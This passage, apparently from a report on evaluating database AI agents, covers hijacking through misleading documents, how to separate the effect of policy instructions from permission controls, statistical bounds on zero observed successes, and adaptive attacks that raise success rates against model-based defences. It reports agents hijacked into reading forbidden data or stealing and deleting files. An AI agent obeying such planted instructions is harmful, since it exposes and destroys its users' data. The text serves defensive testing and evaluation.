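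The figures for resource-draining attacks are less certain for the commercial services than for the open-source systems, because the commercial services don't reveal the token counts and running times that define success. The researchers also gave BigQuery the misleading documents as plain text, which skipped the service's own text extraction step. The result shows what the agent does once it has read a misleading document, but is weaker evidence of how often such a document would reach the agent.

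### Finding out which control did the work

In many of the hijacking attempts that Databricks blocked, the agent cited a policy it had to follow. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that strong, permanent policy instructions reduce hijacking. But Databricks also limited the agent's access through its permission system, Unity Catalog. The researchers didn't switch the controls on and off one at a time, so their results can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the permissions.

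To separate them, a reviewer could run the same attacks in four configurations on test data:

| | Policy instructions on | Policy instructions off |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions on | The system as installed | Shows what the permissions stop |
| Permissions off | Shows what the instructions stop | Shows what the model does unaided |

If the attacks fail with only the permissions on, the protection doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. If they fail only when the instructions are on, a better attack may get through. Customers of a commercial service often can't turn off the instructions, but they may be able to test the permissions alone by sending the forbidden query themselves with the agent's permissions.

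The evidence for DB-GPT's container is stronger, because the researchers saw effects reach the container and not spread beyond it. But DB-GPT differs from the other agents in ways besides its sandbox, so running it with and without the container would give a better estimate of how much the container helps.

### What zero successes can show

None of the 150 hijacking tests on DB-GPT affected the host, but this doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attack has a probability *p* of success and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

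(1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this upper limit. To lower it to 0.1%, a reviewer would need about 3,000 tests without a success.

Even the 2% figure is optimistic, because the tests weren't independent. The 150 attacks came from 30 templates, each adapted to five databases. If each template had the same result on all five, there were effectively only 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. Only 17 of the attacks had any effect in the container, and 17 tests without an escape give a bound of about 16%.

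This calculation is more useful for behaviour that varies between runs, such as a model's response to a planted instruction, than for a fixed rule. If the database blocks a role from reading `employees.department`, sending the same query another 149 times adds almost no information. The reviewer would learn more by trying to reach the column through every view and function the role can use, and by repeating the test after someone changes the permissions.

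An attacker may also get many attempts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried five kinds of attack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Even an attack that works 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts.

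CAISI also recommends reporting the rate for each harm separately. Its five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, so the average is a poor measure of the risk of a serious loss.

### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Wang and colleagues fixed all their attacks before running them, which stopped them from tuning the attacks to get striking results. But a real attacker can study a system's responses and adjust the attack.

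The strongest existing attack on CAISI's agent succeeded 11% of the time. A team then developed new attacks for that particular model using some of the benchmark's tasks, and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Defences against prompt injection show a similar gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an automated attacker revised after seeing the results. On a small Qwen model, the success rate of the strongest attack, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks to 0% on every model, but newly generated attacks had some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones. The new attacks generally worked better against defences that use a model while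 the agent is running.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation before writing an attack, so these rates may be higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A reviewer who needs a reusable set of attacks should therefore collect them from tests on strong models.

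Controls outside the model give an adapting attacker less to exploit. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that developed its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each answer for secrets before the user saw it, let none through in 15,000 attacks. However, checking answers for secrets is a narrower job than controlling a database agent.

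An attacker can still look for a route that the control doesn't cover. To check for one, a reviewer can give a skilled tester the agent's credentials on a copy of the system and ask them to reach a particular forbidden column or outside address by any means. With the credentials, the tester can attack the controls directly, without first misleading a model. If the tester finds nothing, the report should state how long they tried and what access they had. *RAISED* (2026) limits its claims in a similar way. Its automated attacker failed to find a working attack, but only because it never received a useful signal to learn from, and the paper says that such a failure "is not evidence of adaptive robustness."
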